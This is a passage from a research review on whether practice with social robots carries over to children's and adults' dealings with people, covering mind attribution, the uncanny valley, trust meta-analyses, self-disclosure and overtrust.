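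A therapist who changes jobs can prepare a child for the change, and a friend who moves away can still phone. Preparation seems to help with robots too, since guardians in Meng's trial reported no lasting distress when they put Qrobot away. But these guardians had much more warning than the Moxie families and had received advice on how to respond. Their children had also owned the robot for three months at most when the trial began.

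How much a child loses also depends on how the robot affected her contact with other children. If it had already led her to them, losing it is a disappointment, but if it had taken their place, she may be left with less company than she had before it came. Embodied's sales page promoted Moxie both as a route to other children and as a friend in itself. It advertised the missions and quoted a parent who was moved to tears when their son called Moxie his best friend. Turkle considers breakdowns a secondary problem because she thinks these robots do not help vulnerable children even when they work.

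### A machine with part of a mind

At a 2005 symposium on robots for elderly care, Turkle asked participants whether a machine could care. One physician replied that a machine that cuts your toenails, bathes you or talks to you when you are lonely is a caring computer. Turkle fears that people will come to think that caring is only behaviour, and therefore that a nurse offers nothing a robot could not. *AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) describes how machines might lower people's view of each other even if no one adopts the physician's opinion.

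Their argument rests on the inclusion/exclusion model, a theory of judgement associated with Herbert Bless and Norbert Schwarz. Someone asked how far they trust politicians forms a picture of the group from the examples that come to mind. If an example seems moderate and typical, they include it in the picture, and their judgement of the group moves towards it (assimilation). If an example seems extreme or untypical, they leave it out and compare the group with it, so their judgement moves away from it (contrast).

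For instance, people trust politicians in general less just after thinking about one involved in a scandal. The same thing happens when people judge themselves. In one study that Kim and McGill cite, people rated their own athletic ability higher after comparing themselves with the racing driver Niki Lauda, whom the researchers treated as a moderate example, and lower after comparing themselves with Michael Jordan.

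People normally leave robots out of their idea of what humans are like. Kim and McGill argue that they include a robot when it seems to have a mind, especially if it seems to have feelings, because people regard feelings as central to being human. But even people who see a mind in a robot usually credit it with less of one than a person has, so including it lowers their view of people in general.

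Suppose a man rates people at 90 on a humanness scale from 0 to 100, and a robot at 40. If he comes to group the robot with nine people in his mind, the group's average falls from 90 to 85. A robot he rates at 5 would lower the average further if he included it, but he has no reason to. A robot he rates at 90 would not change the average. On this reasoning, the most harmful robots are those that seem to have enough of a mind to be grouped with people but not enough to be considered their equals.

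Kim and McGill report experiments in which people who saw more feeling in a machine saw less humanity in people and treated employees worse. The effect on how human people seemed reversed when the robot had abilities far beyond human ones, such as X-ray vision. These findings conflict with Guingrich and Graziano's expectation that kindness to a machine with an apparent mind will make the user kinder to people. According to Kim and McGill, the same user may come to see people as less human, however politely they treated the machine. Both could be right about one person, who might say "please" more often out of habit but care less about a warehouse worker's conditions.

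One objection is that most of us know hundreds of people, so one robot should hardly matter. If the man in the example had 199 people in mind instead of nine, the robot would lower his average by a quarter of a point. Kim and McGill's participants made their judgements soon after watching or reading about a machine, so the effect may not last.

The first part of this can be answered from the model, in which people judge from what comes to mind at the time, not from everyone they have ever met. A short-lived effect could also matter if it comes at the wrong moment. Companies often start customers with a chatbot and then pass them to an employee, who would meet each customer just when the effect was strongest. This is less of a worry for the girl, who practises on Tuesday evening and doesn't meet her classmate until Wednesday morning.

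Kim and McGill suggest that companies remind customers that they are about to speak to a real person, and stress how machines differ from people. This advice conflicts with the aim of making a practice robot as humanlike as possible so that the skill will transfer. However, Kim and McGill deliberately left out androids. A very lifelike robot might make people feel that their own humanity is threatened, and so insist more strongly on the humanity of others. In that case, making robots more humanlike would do harm only up to a point.

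### What the five views predict

Several of these views could be true of the same child, and a single result will often fit more than one. For example, containment and displacement would both explain why the girl still does not greet her classmates after a month with the robot. If only containment occurs, she should be no worse off than a similar child who never had a robot. If displacement occurs, she should also be spending less time with other children or showing less interest in them, which researchers can find out only by recording how she spends her time.

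| View | Skill with people | Attitude to people | Effect of more human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Improves, provided the robot's help fades and practice moves on to people | Less anxious; otherwise no clear prediction | Helps late in training, but may put learners off at the start |
| Schema | Whatever the user practised, good or bad, becomes more likely with people | Kinder or harsher, depending on how the user treated the robot | More carry-over, but only if the user sees more of a mind in the robot |
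| Containment | No change, even as skill with the robot improves | No change | Little from looks alone; less predictable behaviour might help |
| Displacement | Falls behind for lack of practice | Less patience with people and less interest in them | Harmful if it makes the robot more satisfying company |
| Assimilation | No direct prediction | People seem less human and get less consideration | Harmful if the robot seems to have part of a mind; may reverse if it seems extreme or threatening |

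## When people attribute a mind to a robot, and how deep the attribution goes

The schema and assimilation views both depend on people seeing a mind in the robot, so neither is likely to apply to the girl if she treats her robot like a talking doll. Asking her won't settle whether she sees a mind in it, because she might say that the robot is happy without believing it, or deny that it has feelings and still feel guilty about ignoring it.

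### What leads people to see a mind

A human-like face and body make people more likely to attribute a mind to a robot, but perhaps only past a certain point. Guingrich and Graziano cite a study by Martini and colleagues in which mind attribution began to rise only about halfway along the scale from machine to human, once the face had human features such as eyes and a nose. Yet people respond socially to Keepon, the robot made of two yellow spheres, which is surely well below halfway. Either the threshold does not hold for robots that move, or people can respond socially to a robot without attributing much of a mind to it.

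In *Matter over mind*, Stein, Appel and colleagues (2020) tested how an agent's appearance and description affect the mind people attribute to it. They showed 134 German-speaking participants either a chatbot with only a text window or a humanoid robot with a computer-rendered woman's face. Some read that the agent ran on a simple algorithm, others that it ran on a complex one with empathy and emotions. According to Guingrich and Graziano, people attributed more mental abilities to the humanoid whichever description they had read. But the participants only read vignettes and watched videos, so the experiment measured first impressions.

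The evidence on movement is less direct. *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2023) describes a hospital study in which children aged 3 to 10 chatted, sang and played games with a bear-like robot called Huggable. The children expressed more joy and less sadness when the bear moved, in person or on video, than when it stayed still. But children can enjoy a robot without attributing a mind to it, and a hospital specialist was operating the bear remotely, so the children were in effect talking to a person.

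People also infer a robot's abilities from what it does. For example, when a robot gives more kinds of complex instructions, people expect it to understand more complex instructions.

Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020), in *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, tested how a robot's behaviour and the story told about it affect how much mind people attribute to it, first online and then in person. Online, 77 people saw a photograph of NAO with a text that suggested either a rich mind or a poor one. Those who read the rich-mind text attributed about three quarters of a standard deviation more mind to the robot. Another 62 people watched videos of NAO playing the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move discs between poles. In one version the robot waved, nodded, looked at the player, said "we" and claimed to enjoy the game. In the other it looked only at the game and told the player that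 they were the 27th person to play. The sociable version scored 2.39 for mind on a five-point scale, and the other scored 1.79.

Wallkötter and colleagues then had 99 people at Uppsala University read one of the texts and play the puzzle with a real NAO. The robot was fully autonomous but had to ask the players to move its discs. This time neither the text nor the behaviour made a reliable difference.

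The effects may still have been present in person. Both differences were in the expected direction, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the experiment was too small to detect effects of that size reliably. Wallkötter and colleagues also tested whether the effects were weaker in person than online, and found no significant difference. The online figures have a weakness too, since 170 of the 232 people who completed the video study failed an attention check. Wallkötter and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who meet a robot have many other cues to judge it by, so any one cue influences them less. If so, a therapist who tells the girl that the robot is pleased to see her may influence her less than online studies suggest.

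How much of a mind people attribute to a robot also depends on the observer. Lonely people anthropomorphise more, as the three-factor theory predicts, but Guingrich and Graziano also cite a study in which extraverted people attributed more experience to robots, perhaps because extraverts can want company without being lonely. The same study linked emotional stability to attributing more agency, so people with different personalities may attribute different mental capacities to the same robot.

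### The uncanny valley

More human-likeness can also put people off. In 1970 the Japanese robotics professor Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more human-like, but that liking suddenly gives way to unease when the robots are almost human. He suggested that liking then recovers for figures very close to real people. The dip is called the uncanny valley. Ratajczyk (2025), in *Perceiving Artificial Agents*, recounts Mori's example of shaking what seems to be a living hand and then realising it is artificial. Mori thought movement would strengthen the effect, but he did no experiments.

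An almost human robot may unsettle people because it gives them conflicting perceptual cues, such as realistic skin around artificial eyes, or because they are unsure whether it can feel. Researchers have developed this second idea into an "uncanny valley of mind", in which a machine unsettles people because its mental abilities seem too close to ours, even if it looks nothing like us.

The original uncanny valley curve has only partial support. Ratajczyk and colleagues analysed more than 220,000 YouTube comments about robots and found that comments became more negative as robots became more human-like overall. They found a valley only when they looked at facial features.

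Several experiments support the idea that machines seem eerier when people attribute minds to them. Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner gave 45 people a text that described a supercomputer as able to feel, as able to act on its own, or as a plain machine. People found the one that could feel the most unsettling. In *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) used written descriptions of robots. People found robots that feel eerier than robots that plan, and robots that plan eerier than mere tools. In *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, Stein and Ohler (2017) showed 92 people the same virtual-reality scene of two characters. Those who believed the characters were autonomous AI found them eerier.

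Not all studies find that robots seem eerier when people attribute minds to them. In a later virtual-reality experiment by Ratajczyk and colleagues, participants met a character that looked like a robot or a human, and believed that an AI or a person controlled it. The robot-looking character was eerier, but participants' beliefs about its mind had no reliable effect on eeriness. Guingrich and Graziano cite a study in which characters seemed less eerie the more people thought they had a typical human mind. *People treat social robots as real social agents* (Eng, Chi and Gray, 2023) reports that Kai Chi Yam and colleagues made human-like robots less uncanny by reducing the robots' apparent capacity to feel. But in a hotel staffed by robots, Yam's team found that people liked the robots more, and forgave their mistakes more readily, when the robots seemed to have feelings.

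The setting may explain some of this. People who read about a new generation of robots with real emotions are imagining a rather alarming future, whereas hotel guests are dealing with a robot that brings their luggage. Appel and colleagues found a weaker effect when the robot was intended for nursing, where people may want it to have some feeling. The type of ability also matters. Grundke, Stein and Appel, in *Mind reading machines*, found that robots that detect people's thoughts were eerier than those that detect their emotions, so robots do not simply become eerier the more they deal with feelings.

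Unease is weak evidence that people believe a robot has a mind. A ghost story can frighten someone who does not believe in ghosts, and most of these experiments asked people to imagine a mind that the researchers had described.

### Signs of attribution and stated beliefs

Jaime Banks (2019) compared what people say about a robot's mind with how they reason about its behaviour. Her online survey showed each of 469 people one of four agents called Ray, either a human or one of three robots that differed in human-likeness. She adapted five tests that psychologists use to study how people reason about minds. In the well-known Sally-Anne test, for example, a character puts something away and leaves, and somebody else moves it. Respondents have to credit her with a false belief to predict that she will look in the old place. Banks also asked participants directly whether Ray had a mind and how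 confident they were in their answer.

People reasoned about the robots much as they did about the human, provided the social cues were similar. But their results on these tests did not correlate with whether they said Ray had a mind. Guingrich and Graziano take this as evidence that people can attribute a mind without being aware of it, as the schema view requires.

People may reason about a robot's mental states without believing that it has any. A reader can work out where a character in a novel will look for her keys without thinking that she exists, and chess players say that a program "wants" to protect its queen. Banks's result is good evidence that asking people directly misses much of how they think about robots, but it does not show that those who answered "no" secretly believed "yes".

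Direct answers also have some value. Guingrich and Graziano describe a laboratory study of 48 people in which a robot brought participants food during a film, remarked that the room needed cleaning and asked for help. Those who rated the robot as more agentic helped it more quickly. But helping a robot tidy up takes very little effort, so we can't infer much about how deeply they believed it was agentic from that either.

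Young people's answers about robots can seem contradictory. Clark and Fischer discuss a study by Peter Kahn and colleagues in which 90 participants aged 9 to 15 spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that hidden operators controlled. Afterwards, 60 per cent said Robovie had feelings, but 89 per cent said a person could sell it. Asked whether it was a living being, 14 per cent said yes, 48 per cent said no and the other 38 per cent would not commit to either answer. One described it as "half living, half not".

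Recent surveys about AI raise the same problem of interpretation. Comșa (2026) reports in *AI and Consciousness* that around 20 per cent of a representative sample of American adults thought sentient AI already existed. In another study covered there, most people were willing to attribute at least some consciousness to a chatbot, but also to a robot vacuum cleaner, and it seems unlikely that many of them worry about how the vacuum cleaner feels.

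People may attribute a mind to a machine more because of what it talks about than because of how much it knows. Comșa describes a small Korean study by Kang and colleagues (2026), in which people read conversations with a chatbot and judged how likely it was to be conscious. Chatbots that reflected on their own thinking or expressed emotion seemed more conscious, while those that displayed more knowledge seemed less so. A robot that runs on a language model can talk about its feelings at length, which a NAO with a few recorded phrases cannot. If these findings hold for robots, people would attribute a mind to such a robot more readily, even if it had the same body as the NAO. But the participants only read text, and even if more people said that a machine was conscious, we would not know how seriously they meant it.

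### Robots as characters

Clark and Fischer think that people treat a social robot as a depiction of a social agent, much as they treat a puppet. They distinguish three things that people can see in a depiction. In Michelangelo's *David*, these are a block of marble, a statue, and the young man about to fight Goliath. In Honda's humanoid Asimo, they are a machine made of metal and plastic, a figure shaped like a person, and a character who likes to kick footballs. Someone who plays football with Asimo responds to the character while still aware of the machine. The pretence takes little effort, just as someone absorbed in a novel does not have to decide again at each sentence to imagine the story.

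Clark and Fischer's best example is a brief encounter between three Danes and Smooth, a serving robot without arms. Smooth offered them water and said "Cheers!" One of them, whom Clark and Fischer call Beth, raised her glass and said "Cheers" back. Her friends didn't reply to the robot at all. Beth then spoke to them in Danish in front of Smooth, which had addressed them in English. That would have been rude if Smooth had been a person.

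People vary a good deal in whether they play along with a robot. In Kahn's study, 97 per cent of participants returned Robovie's greeting, compared with 78 per cent of people whom Smooth greeted in a concert hall and 40 per cent of those greeted by a robotic wheelchair in a laboratory. Clark and Fischer argue that responses this variable cannot be automatic, as Nass supposed they were. Nass could reply that a wheelchair provides fewer of the cues that trigger the habit, but that does not explain why Beth answered Smooth when her friends, who saw the same robot, did not.

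On this account, people can have real feelings about a robot without believing that it has feelings. Clark and Fischer cite an experiment in which people watched a man choke Pleo, a small dinosaur robot, and bang its head on a table. These viewers were more aroused and reported more pity for Pleo than those who saw him stroke it. Similarly, about a fifth of the 150 women in another study cried at a clip from the film *Steel Magnolias* in which a mother grieves for her daughter, though presumably none of them thought that the actress had lost a child.

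Clark and Fischer explain the answers about Robovie in the same way, saying that the character has feelings and the machine is for sale. But people would also say that a dog has feelings and that its owner can sell it, and a dog is not a depiction. Clark and Fischer's reply to critics, *On depicting social agents* (2023), quotes a suggestion by Friedman and Tasimi that fits the dog better: people may see robots as genuine agents with limited minds and limited moral worth. The difference matters for assimilation because Kim and McGill expect a robot with a limited mind to lower people's view of humanity.

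### Werewolves and talking cats

Eng and colleagues object that knowing something is a depiction hardly matters when it is in front of you. Visitors to a haunted house scream at the werewolves even though they know they are actors. Eng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people had to switch off a robotic cat while it pleaded with them. The participants knew that this would erase its memories and personality, and they bargained with it and apologised. One told it, "No! I really have to do it now, I'm sorry!"

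The haunted house example supports Clark and Fischer at least as well. The visitors scream, but they do not call the police or try to rescue their friends, as they would if they thought the werewolves were real. Similarly, the person who apologised to the cat was about to switch it off. Clark and Fischer imagine a woman who sees a forklift injure a man's arm and calls an ambulance. If it had damaged Asimo's arm instead, she would contact the owner, without urgency. This is only a thought experiment, but the participants who gave a robot the maximum shock in the repeat of Milgram's experiment behaved similarly.

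Eng and colleagues have a stronger case in a repeat of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. People went along with a robot that misjudged the length of a line, as Asch's participants had gone along with other people. The participants gave wrong answers to a real question, which is harder to explain as playing along with a character. Eng and colleagues also cite a finding that workers were more spiteful towards critical robot supervisors when the robots were more human-like, and argue that nobody has reason to retaliate against a depiction. This argument is less convincing, because people can react to depictions even when they have no reason to. Clark, for example, admits to shouting "Watch out!" at characters in crime films.

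Clark and Fischer also argue that people who credit a gadget with free will are speaking metaphorically, and would say no if asked whether a hugging pillow *literally* has a mind of its own. That is probably true of pillows, but given Banks's survey, a denial can't settle how people think about robots. A larger problem is that their account is hard to refute, because it can explain both kindness to a robot (the person is absorbed in the pretence) and indifference (the person has declined to join in). A better test would make kindness cost people money, for example by asking them to give up their own payment to keep a robot from being erased, which people who were only pretending should mostly refuse to do.

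The evidence so far on adults fits Clark and Fischer's account better than the idea that people sincerely believe robots feel. Children may be different. By the age of three or four they can switch between directing a game of make-believe and acting in it, but they do not tell fictional worlds apart as adults do until they are seven or older. The girl was seven, so she may or may not have been able to do this. Clark and Fischer call it an open question what children understand about robots at each age.

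### What this means for carry-over

If the girl sincerely thinks that her robot feels, both the schema view and the assimilation view can apply to her. She might instead deny that it feels but keep having the impression that it does, as people still see an optical illusion after learning how it works. Comșa suggests that AI can have this effect. The schema argument would still apply in that case, since it requires only that the schema be active while she practises. Researchers who sorted children by what they said about the robot would put her in the wrong group.

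If the girl is playing along with a character, rehearsal can still work. A therapist who pretends to be a shop assistant does not deceive anyone, and the client still practises asking for a refund. Clark and Fischer point out that when someone plays football with Asimo, the ball and the kicks are real. The girl's hello is real in the same way, but her reason for saying it is different, because she is not trying to please anyone she believes to be there. Rudeness to the robot should also matter less, since she could treat it as part of the game, like making one puppet hit another.

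Pretending that a robot has a mind offers less protection against assimilation, because assimilation only requires the robot to come to mind as an example when someone thinks about people. A fictional character could conceivably come to mind in the same way, although people have more reason to exclude it as an example if they think of it as fiction.

The line between playing a part and dealing with someone may also be less sharp than Clark and Fischer suggest. *Who's there*, another of the published commentaries, argues that all social interaction involves depicting social roles. A job interviewer and a candidate are both playing parts, so practice with an android interviewer would have much in common with a real interview. The boy whose sister was crying had no such part to play, and rehearsing roles with a robot would have helped him less.

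## Whether human-likeness raises trust and self-disclosure

Even role-play with a robot takes some trust. A young man rehearsing a job interview with an android has to believe that its questions resemble an employer's, or he won't bother to prepare his answers. If he wants to practise explaining why he lost his last job, he also has to be willing to tell the robot about it. Self-disclosure helps the training because a therapist can't work on a difficulty that the learner hides. He may also want to get better at self-disclosure itself, since people make friends partly by telling each other things a little at a time, and many find it hard to judge how much to say and when.

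If people trust a human-like robot more, they might practise with it longer and more honestly. This could indirectly help them transfer social behaviour to their interactions with other people, even if they learned nothing extra in any single session.

### Trusting what a robot can do and what it will do

In *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots*, Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2021) distinguish "competency trust", the belief that a robot is reliable, from "social trust", the belief that it will keep its word. We make the same distinction with people when we trust a surgeon's competence or a friend's goodwill. The girl who practises greetings might be sure that her robot would never tell on her but still not believe its answers to her sums.

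People's stated trust in a robot can also differ from how they act. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe SWORD, a military robot system sent to Iraq in 2007. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because it had made unexpected movements and they did not trust it to work safely. Most researchers have no such test of reliance and instead ask participants how far they trust the robot, usually once, after a short session. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) reports that most studies of trust and the uncanny valley still used subjective measures.

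Games with real stakes come closer to measuring reliance. In an investment game, a player hands money to a partner, the sum grows, and the partner decides how much to give back, so a player who hands over more is relying more on the partner. In *When Do We Cooperate with Robots?* (Zanatto, 2019), people played such games with robots. When returns were low, participants looked more for human-like cues, while machine-like robots were better suited to high returns. A human-like manner may therefore matter most when a robot gives people little reason to trust it.

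### What the meta-analyses found

In a meta-analysis, Hancock and colleagues put the results of 10 correlational and 11 experimental studies on a common scale and averaged them. In the correlational studies, trust correlated with the robot's performance, such as how often it failed (0.34), but hardly at all with attributes such as its personality, human-likeness and how close it stood (0.03). In the experiments, attributes changed trust by about half a standard deviation (0.47), compared with 0.71 for performance.

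This is good evidence that reliability matters, though only two of the experiments tested performance. It provides much less evidence about human-likeness, which the analysis combined with other attributes. *Evolving Trust in Robots*, a later update, added factors about the person and the setting, for which the first analysis found few studies.

In 2021, Eileen Roesler and her colleagues pooled 78 studies of human-like robot design, with about 6,000 participants, and found a medium-sized benefit overall. However, most of the studies concerned how people perceived the robot, and there was no benefit for perceived safety, empathy or task performance. The benefits were most consistent when the robot had a social purpose, which is encouraging for practice partners, although people can think well of a robot without relying on it.

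Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, separated human-likeness into its parts. They pooled 44 effect sizes for trust, from 4,147 participants, each comparing a more human-like version of a robot or virtual agent with a more machine-like one. The overall correlation was between 0.14 and 0.17, so human-likeness explained only two or three per cent of the variation in trust. (They give a range because some studies said only that a result was not significant. Xu and colleagues first counted these as zero and then left them out.)

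Appearance had the smallest effect, at 0.10 to 0.12, and a human voice had only a slightly larger one, at 0.13. Language (0.22), movement (0.20 to 0.31) and facial cues such as gaze (0.17 to 0.28) tended to matter more. If these figures hold for practice robots, a designer who wants learners to trust one should focus more on its language and movement than on realistic skin.

*The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025) is the largest of these analyses, covering 62 studies and 18,878 participants. It found a moderate positive correlation between human-like features and trust. The correlation was weaker for physical robots than for agents without a body, and weaker when people met the agent in person than remotely. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found larger effects when the robot was physically present.

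The two teams pooled different studies, and nobody has yet explained the disagreement. In *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, Esterwood, Guan and colleagues compared physical robots with versions on a screen or in virtual reality. They found no reliable difference in how human-like or socially present the robots seemed, but they didn't analyse trust. We can't yet assume that an effect on trust in an online study will be the same size for a child sitting across a table from NAO.

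The evidence on children is weaker still. Stower and colleagues pooled 20 studies and found no reliable effect of human-likeness on social trust. The estimate was 0.18 standard deviations in favour of the more human-like partner, and the margin of error just included zero. For competency trust, the direction of the effect depended on the statistical model, which makes it a poor basis for design. Human-likeness seemed to raise competency trust slightly when they analysed it alone (0.17, not significant), and to lower it when they analysed it together with social trust (−0.26, significant).

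The studies were also far too small to reliably detect an effect on social trust of the size Stower and colleagues estimated. A typical study had about an 11 per cent chance of detecting it, and an experiment comparing two groups would need 491 children in each to have a good chance. Stower and colleagues counted robots that made mistakes as "human-like", because earlier research had found that errors make robots seem more human. They left out studies of autistic children, for whom designers have built many of the practice robots.

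### Warmth without a human shape

People may trust a human-like robot because it seems kind or capable, in which case a plainer robot with the same qualities should be trusted as much. Lara Christoforakos and her colleagues tested this in two online experiments published in 2021. They varied a robot's competence in one and its warmth in the other, and in both they also varied how human-like it was. Competence and warmth each raised trust, but neither effect depended on how human-like they had made the robot.

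The link between a robot's perceived warmth or competence and its perceived trustworthiness varied with how human-like participants found the robot. Participants' impressions of human-likeness and the robot's actual design therefore produced different results within the same experiments. The result for design is stronger evidence because the researchers controlled the design, whereas people who see a robot as human-like may differ from others in many ways, including how readily they trust anything.

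In some studies, livelier or more emotional robots elicited less trust or less intimate disclosure. Stower and colleagues describe one in which children rated a robot that showed no emotion higher for social trust than one that did. In another, with 75 children aged 8 to 11, the children said less intimate things to an energetic robot than to a calmer one. Perhaps a calm robot seems more willing to listen. Among adults, Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less willing to give private information to a computer agent when only its face or only its voice was human than when the two matched.

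Human-likeness may also make a robot's mistakes more damaging. Criminal Law Library Blog's *When Humanlike Robots Make Mistakes* describes research by Yigit Topoglu and colleagues, published in *Science Robotics*, in which people tended to take a socially expressive robot's errors more as social violations than as technical failures. If an android interviewer asks the young man a question he has just answered, he may feel snubbed, whereas with a plainer machine he might have blamed the software. Someone who already expects people to find him boring could take this badly.

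### What people tell a robot

McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues note in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that researchers often define trust as making oneself vulnerable to another party. By that definition, telling a robot something private is an act of trust, and Stower and colleagues accordingly counted self-disclosure as a measure of social trust. But people also confide in diaries and in strangers on trains, probably not because they have found them trustworthy. A learner who talks freely to a robot may trust it, or may think it doesn't matter what he tells it.

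In three experiments by Guy Laban and colleagues, each participant talked to a person, a humanoid NAO robot and a voice assistant with no human-like body. Overall, participants disclosed more to the person than to either machine. The listener's form also affected how much they said and what their disclosures were like, and they were generally aware of these differences. This is some evidence that people disclose more to more human-like listeners. However, a person differs from a NAO in much more than looks, for instance in understanding what someone has just said.

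People may open up more once they know the robot. In a later study by Laban and colleagues, participants talked online with the humanoid Pepper ten times over five weeks. They told it more as the weeks passed, found its replies more comforting and reported feeling less lonely. Laban and colleagues later held similar conversations with people caring for a relative or friend, who also disclosed more over time. Novelty can't easily explain the increase in disclosure, because it should have worn off. But without a comparison group that talked to a person or kept a diary, we can't tell how much was due to the robot and how much to participants being asked regularly how they were.

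A child who won't tell an adult about bullying might tell a robot, so the question matters in practice. Cindy Bethel and her colleagues first found that nursery children were about as willing to share a secret with a robot as with an adult who prompted them similarly. They then had either a NAO robot or a person interview 60 children aged 8 to 12 about bullying. The children were more likely to tell the robot than the person that others teased them about their looks.

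That result is striking because a child might be ashamed to mention being teased about their looks. But an interview contains many questions, and a difference on one of them can arise by chance. Stower and colleagues, who included both of Bethel's studies, say that comparisons of human and robot interviewers often find no systematic difference. They also list two studies in which Kaspar interviewed children aged 7 to 9 at school and researchers counted the words the children used or the pieces of information they gave. The evidence suggests that a robot can often interview children about as well as an adult can, which could still be useful where trained interviewers are scarce.

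### Nobody there to judge

In 2014 Gale Lucas and her colleagues published an experiment whose results seem to conflict with Laban's. Participants had a health-screening interview with a virtual woman on a screen. The researchers led some to believe that she was fully automated and others to believe that a person was controlling her. Those who thought she was automated reported less fear of self-disclosure and made less effort to give a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

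Here the interviewer's human-likeness stayed the same while the belief about who was listening changed. So a robot that everyone knows to be a machine, but that has a friendly face and an attentive manner, could in principle offer both warmth and freedom from judgement. The two conflict if a lifelike manner makes the speaker feel that the robot might think badly of him, and participants in Kumazaki's android interviews found the first interview stressful.

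The subject of the conversation may explain some of the difference between the two sets of results. Someone describing a pleasant weekend wants an interested listener, and a person is better at that, but someone admitting to heavy drinking may care more about not being despised. If so, human-likeness should help with ordinary conversation and hinder confession. Neither Laban nor Lucas tested this directly, and their experiments differ in too many other ways for a comparison to settle it.

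Why people open up matters for transfer because it determines what they practise. Suppose the young man tells a robot that he was sacked for arguing with his manager, and does so because the robot can't think less of him. He has practised finding the words and saying them aloud, but not watching an employer's face as he speaks, which may be the part he dreads. On the containment view, he has left out most of the skill, while on the rehearsal view he has made a start and the therapist can add the rest in steps.

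Bethel's interviews, by contrast, were meant to get information that an adult could act on. If a girl tells a robot that other children tease her, the interview has succeeded, even if she never learns to tell a teacher herself.

### Making friends with a robot

Two experiments in Türkiye come closer to testing whether trust and openness with a robot carry over to other people. Psychologists there adapted the "fast friendship" procedure, in which two strangers take turns asking each other increasingly personal questions. Earlier researchers had used it between ethnic groups, for example to improve relations between Hungarians and Roma. The Turkish team treated robots as another unfamiliar group and tested whether befriending one would make people warmer towards robots, and perhaps also towards groups of people not involved in the experiment.

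In the first experiment, 52 students each met a Pepper robot called Doğa, a Turkish name for either sex, while another 51 filled in the questionnaire without seeing a robot. A moderator introduced the student to Doğa, and then the student and the robot each asked the other five questions. The student chose questions from a list of eight, and Doğa gave prepared answers. Doğa's own questions became gradually more personal. Before each one, it turned towards a list on the table as if choosing, although an experimenter in another room was operating it.

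Students who had talked with Doğa felt more positive towards social robots than the other students did. They also expressed more trust, sympathy and respect, and anthropomorphised robots more. The trust questions were partly about willingness to share personal information with a robot. Only 49 students answered them because of a technical error.

This experiment could not show whether the conversation mattered or whether meeting any robot would have had the same effect. The second experiment, with 148 adults from the general public, therefore added a group who spent a couple of minutes filling in a consent form in a room with the silent robot. Being in the room with it made no detectable difference to trust. People who talked with the robot trusted robots more than either of the other groups did, by about one point on a seven-point scale compared with people who had seen no robot. They also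 felt more sympathy for robots, but this time their overall attitude to social robots did not reliably improve.

In the second experiment, trust rose without a reliable rise in anthropomorphism. In the first, anthropomorphism did rise, but it didn't account for the warmer attitudes. So a good conversation can apparently make people trust robots more without making robots seem to have much more of a mind. The experiments don't show that the personal questions were responsible, because no group had an equally friendly chat about an impersonal topic such as the weather. They also don't show whether a plainer robot would have done as well, since everyone who met a robot met Pepper.

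The researchers also asked participants how warmly they felt towards 15 other groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. The conversation had no detectable overall effect on these ratings in either experiment. In the first, students who had befriended Doğa gave an average of 76.0 to a set of groups that included homeless, elderly and disabled people, and the other students gave 76.7.

The researchers did find indirect effects. An indirect effect here is the amount the conversation raised sympathy for robots, multiplied by the extra warmth towards another group that went with each point of sympathy. In the second experiment, the conversation raised sympathy by 0.75 points, and each point went with roughly 2.5 degrees more warmth towards homeless, elderly and disabled people. The indirect effect was therefore about 1.9 degrees.

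However, only the first step rests on random assignment. The second is a correlation between participants' self-reports. A soft-hearted person may feel sorry for both robots and homeless people, so making someone feel sorrier for a robot need not change how they feel about anyone else. We therefore can't multiply the two estimates to find out how much the experiment changed participants' feelings about homeless people.

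Indirect effects can also offset each other. In the second experiment, trust in robots went with *less* warmth towards the same groups, an indirect effect of −2.9 degrees. The researchers suggest that people who had come to see robots as competent judged groups with a reputation for low competence more harshly by comparison. That is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The effect through sympathy is therefore incomplete evidence that befriending a robot reduces prejudice, because the effect through trust is larger and runs in the opposite direction.

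The experiments do not rule out carry-over either. With about 50 people in each condition, they could reliably detect only a difference of six or seven degrees or more, and a single short conversation with a robot is unlikely to produce a difference that large. Even a clear result would have applied only to feelings about groups.

A more direct test of whether self-disclosure transfers from robots to people would be easy to arrange. One group could play the question game with the robot over several sessions, while a comparison group spent the same time with it on something impersonal. Both groups could then play the game with a human stranger, and raters who did not know which group each participant was in could score how much that person revealed and how personal it was. If the practice transfers, the first group should tell the stranger more, or at least find it easier to start.

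### Trusting too much

Hancock and colleagues point out that people who trust a robot too much may rely on it when they shouldn't, while those who trust it too little may refuse to use it. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues reported an experiment in which a robot guided people to a room, where smoke and a fire alarm then simulated an emergency. All 26 participants followed the robot's directions on the way out, even though half had seen it navigate badly minutes before. The robot was wheeled rather than humanoid, so overtrust evidently doesn't require a human-like appearance.

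Children may be especially likely to go along with a robot. Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues repeated Asch's line-judging experiment with children aged 7 to 9 and a group of small humanoid robots that gave wrong answers. The children made more mistakes than when they answered alone, and about three quarters of their wrong answers matched the robots'. Adults in the same situation resisted the robots' influence. A seven-year-old might therefore accept a practice robot's rule that you should always look people in the eye, even when a classmate is visibly uncomfortable.

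People who confide in a robot also risk their privacy, because someone may well be listening. In eight of the ten studies of children's social trust that Stower and colleagues analysed, a hidden person operated the robot, so children who thought they were telling a secret to a machine were often telling an adult too. Commercial products can expose children to people with bad motives. In 2017 Germany's telecommunications regulator banned Cayla, an internet-connected talking doll, as a concealed surveillance device, partly because strangers nearby could connect to it through an unsecured Bluetooth link.

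A therapist can reduce the risk by telling learners which people will hear the recordings. But if Lucas's results apply to robots, learners may say less when they know a person will be listening.

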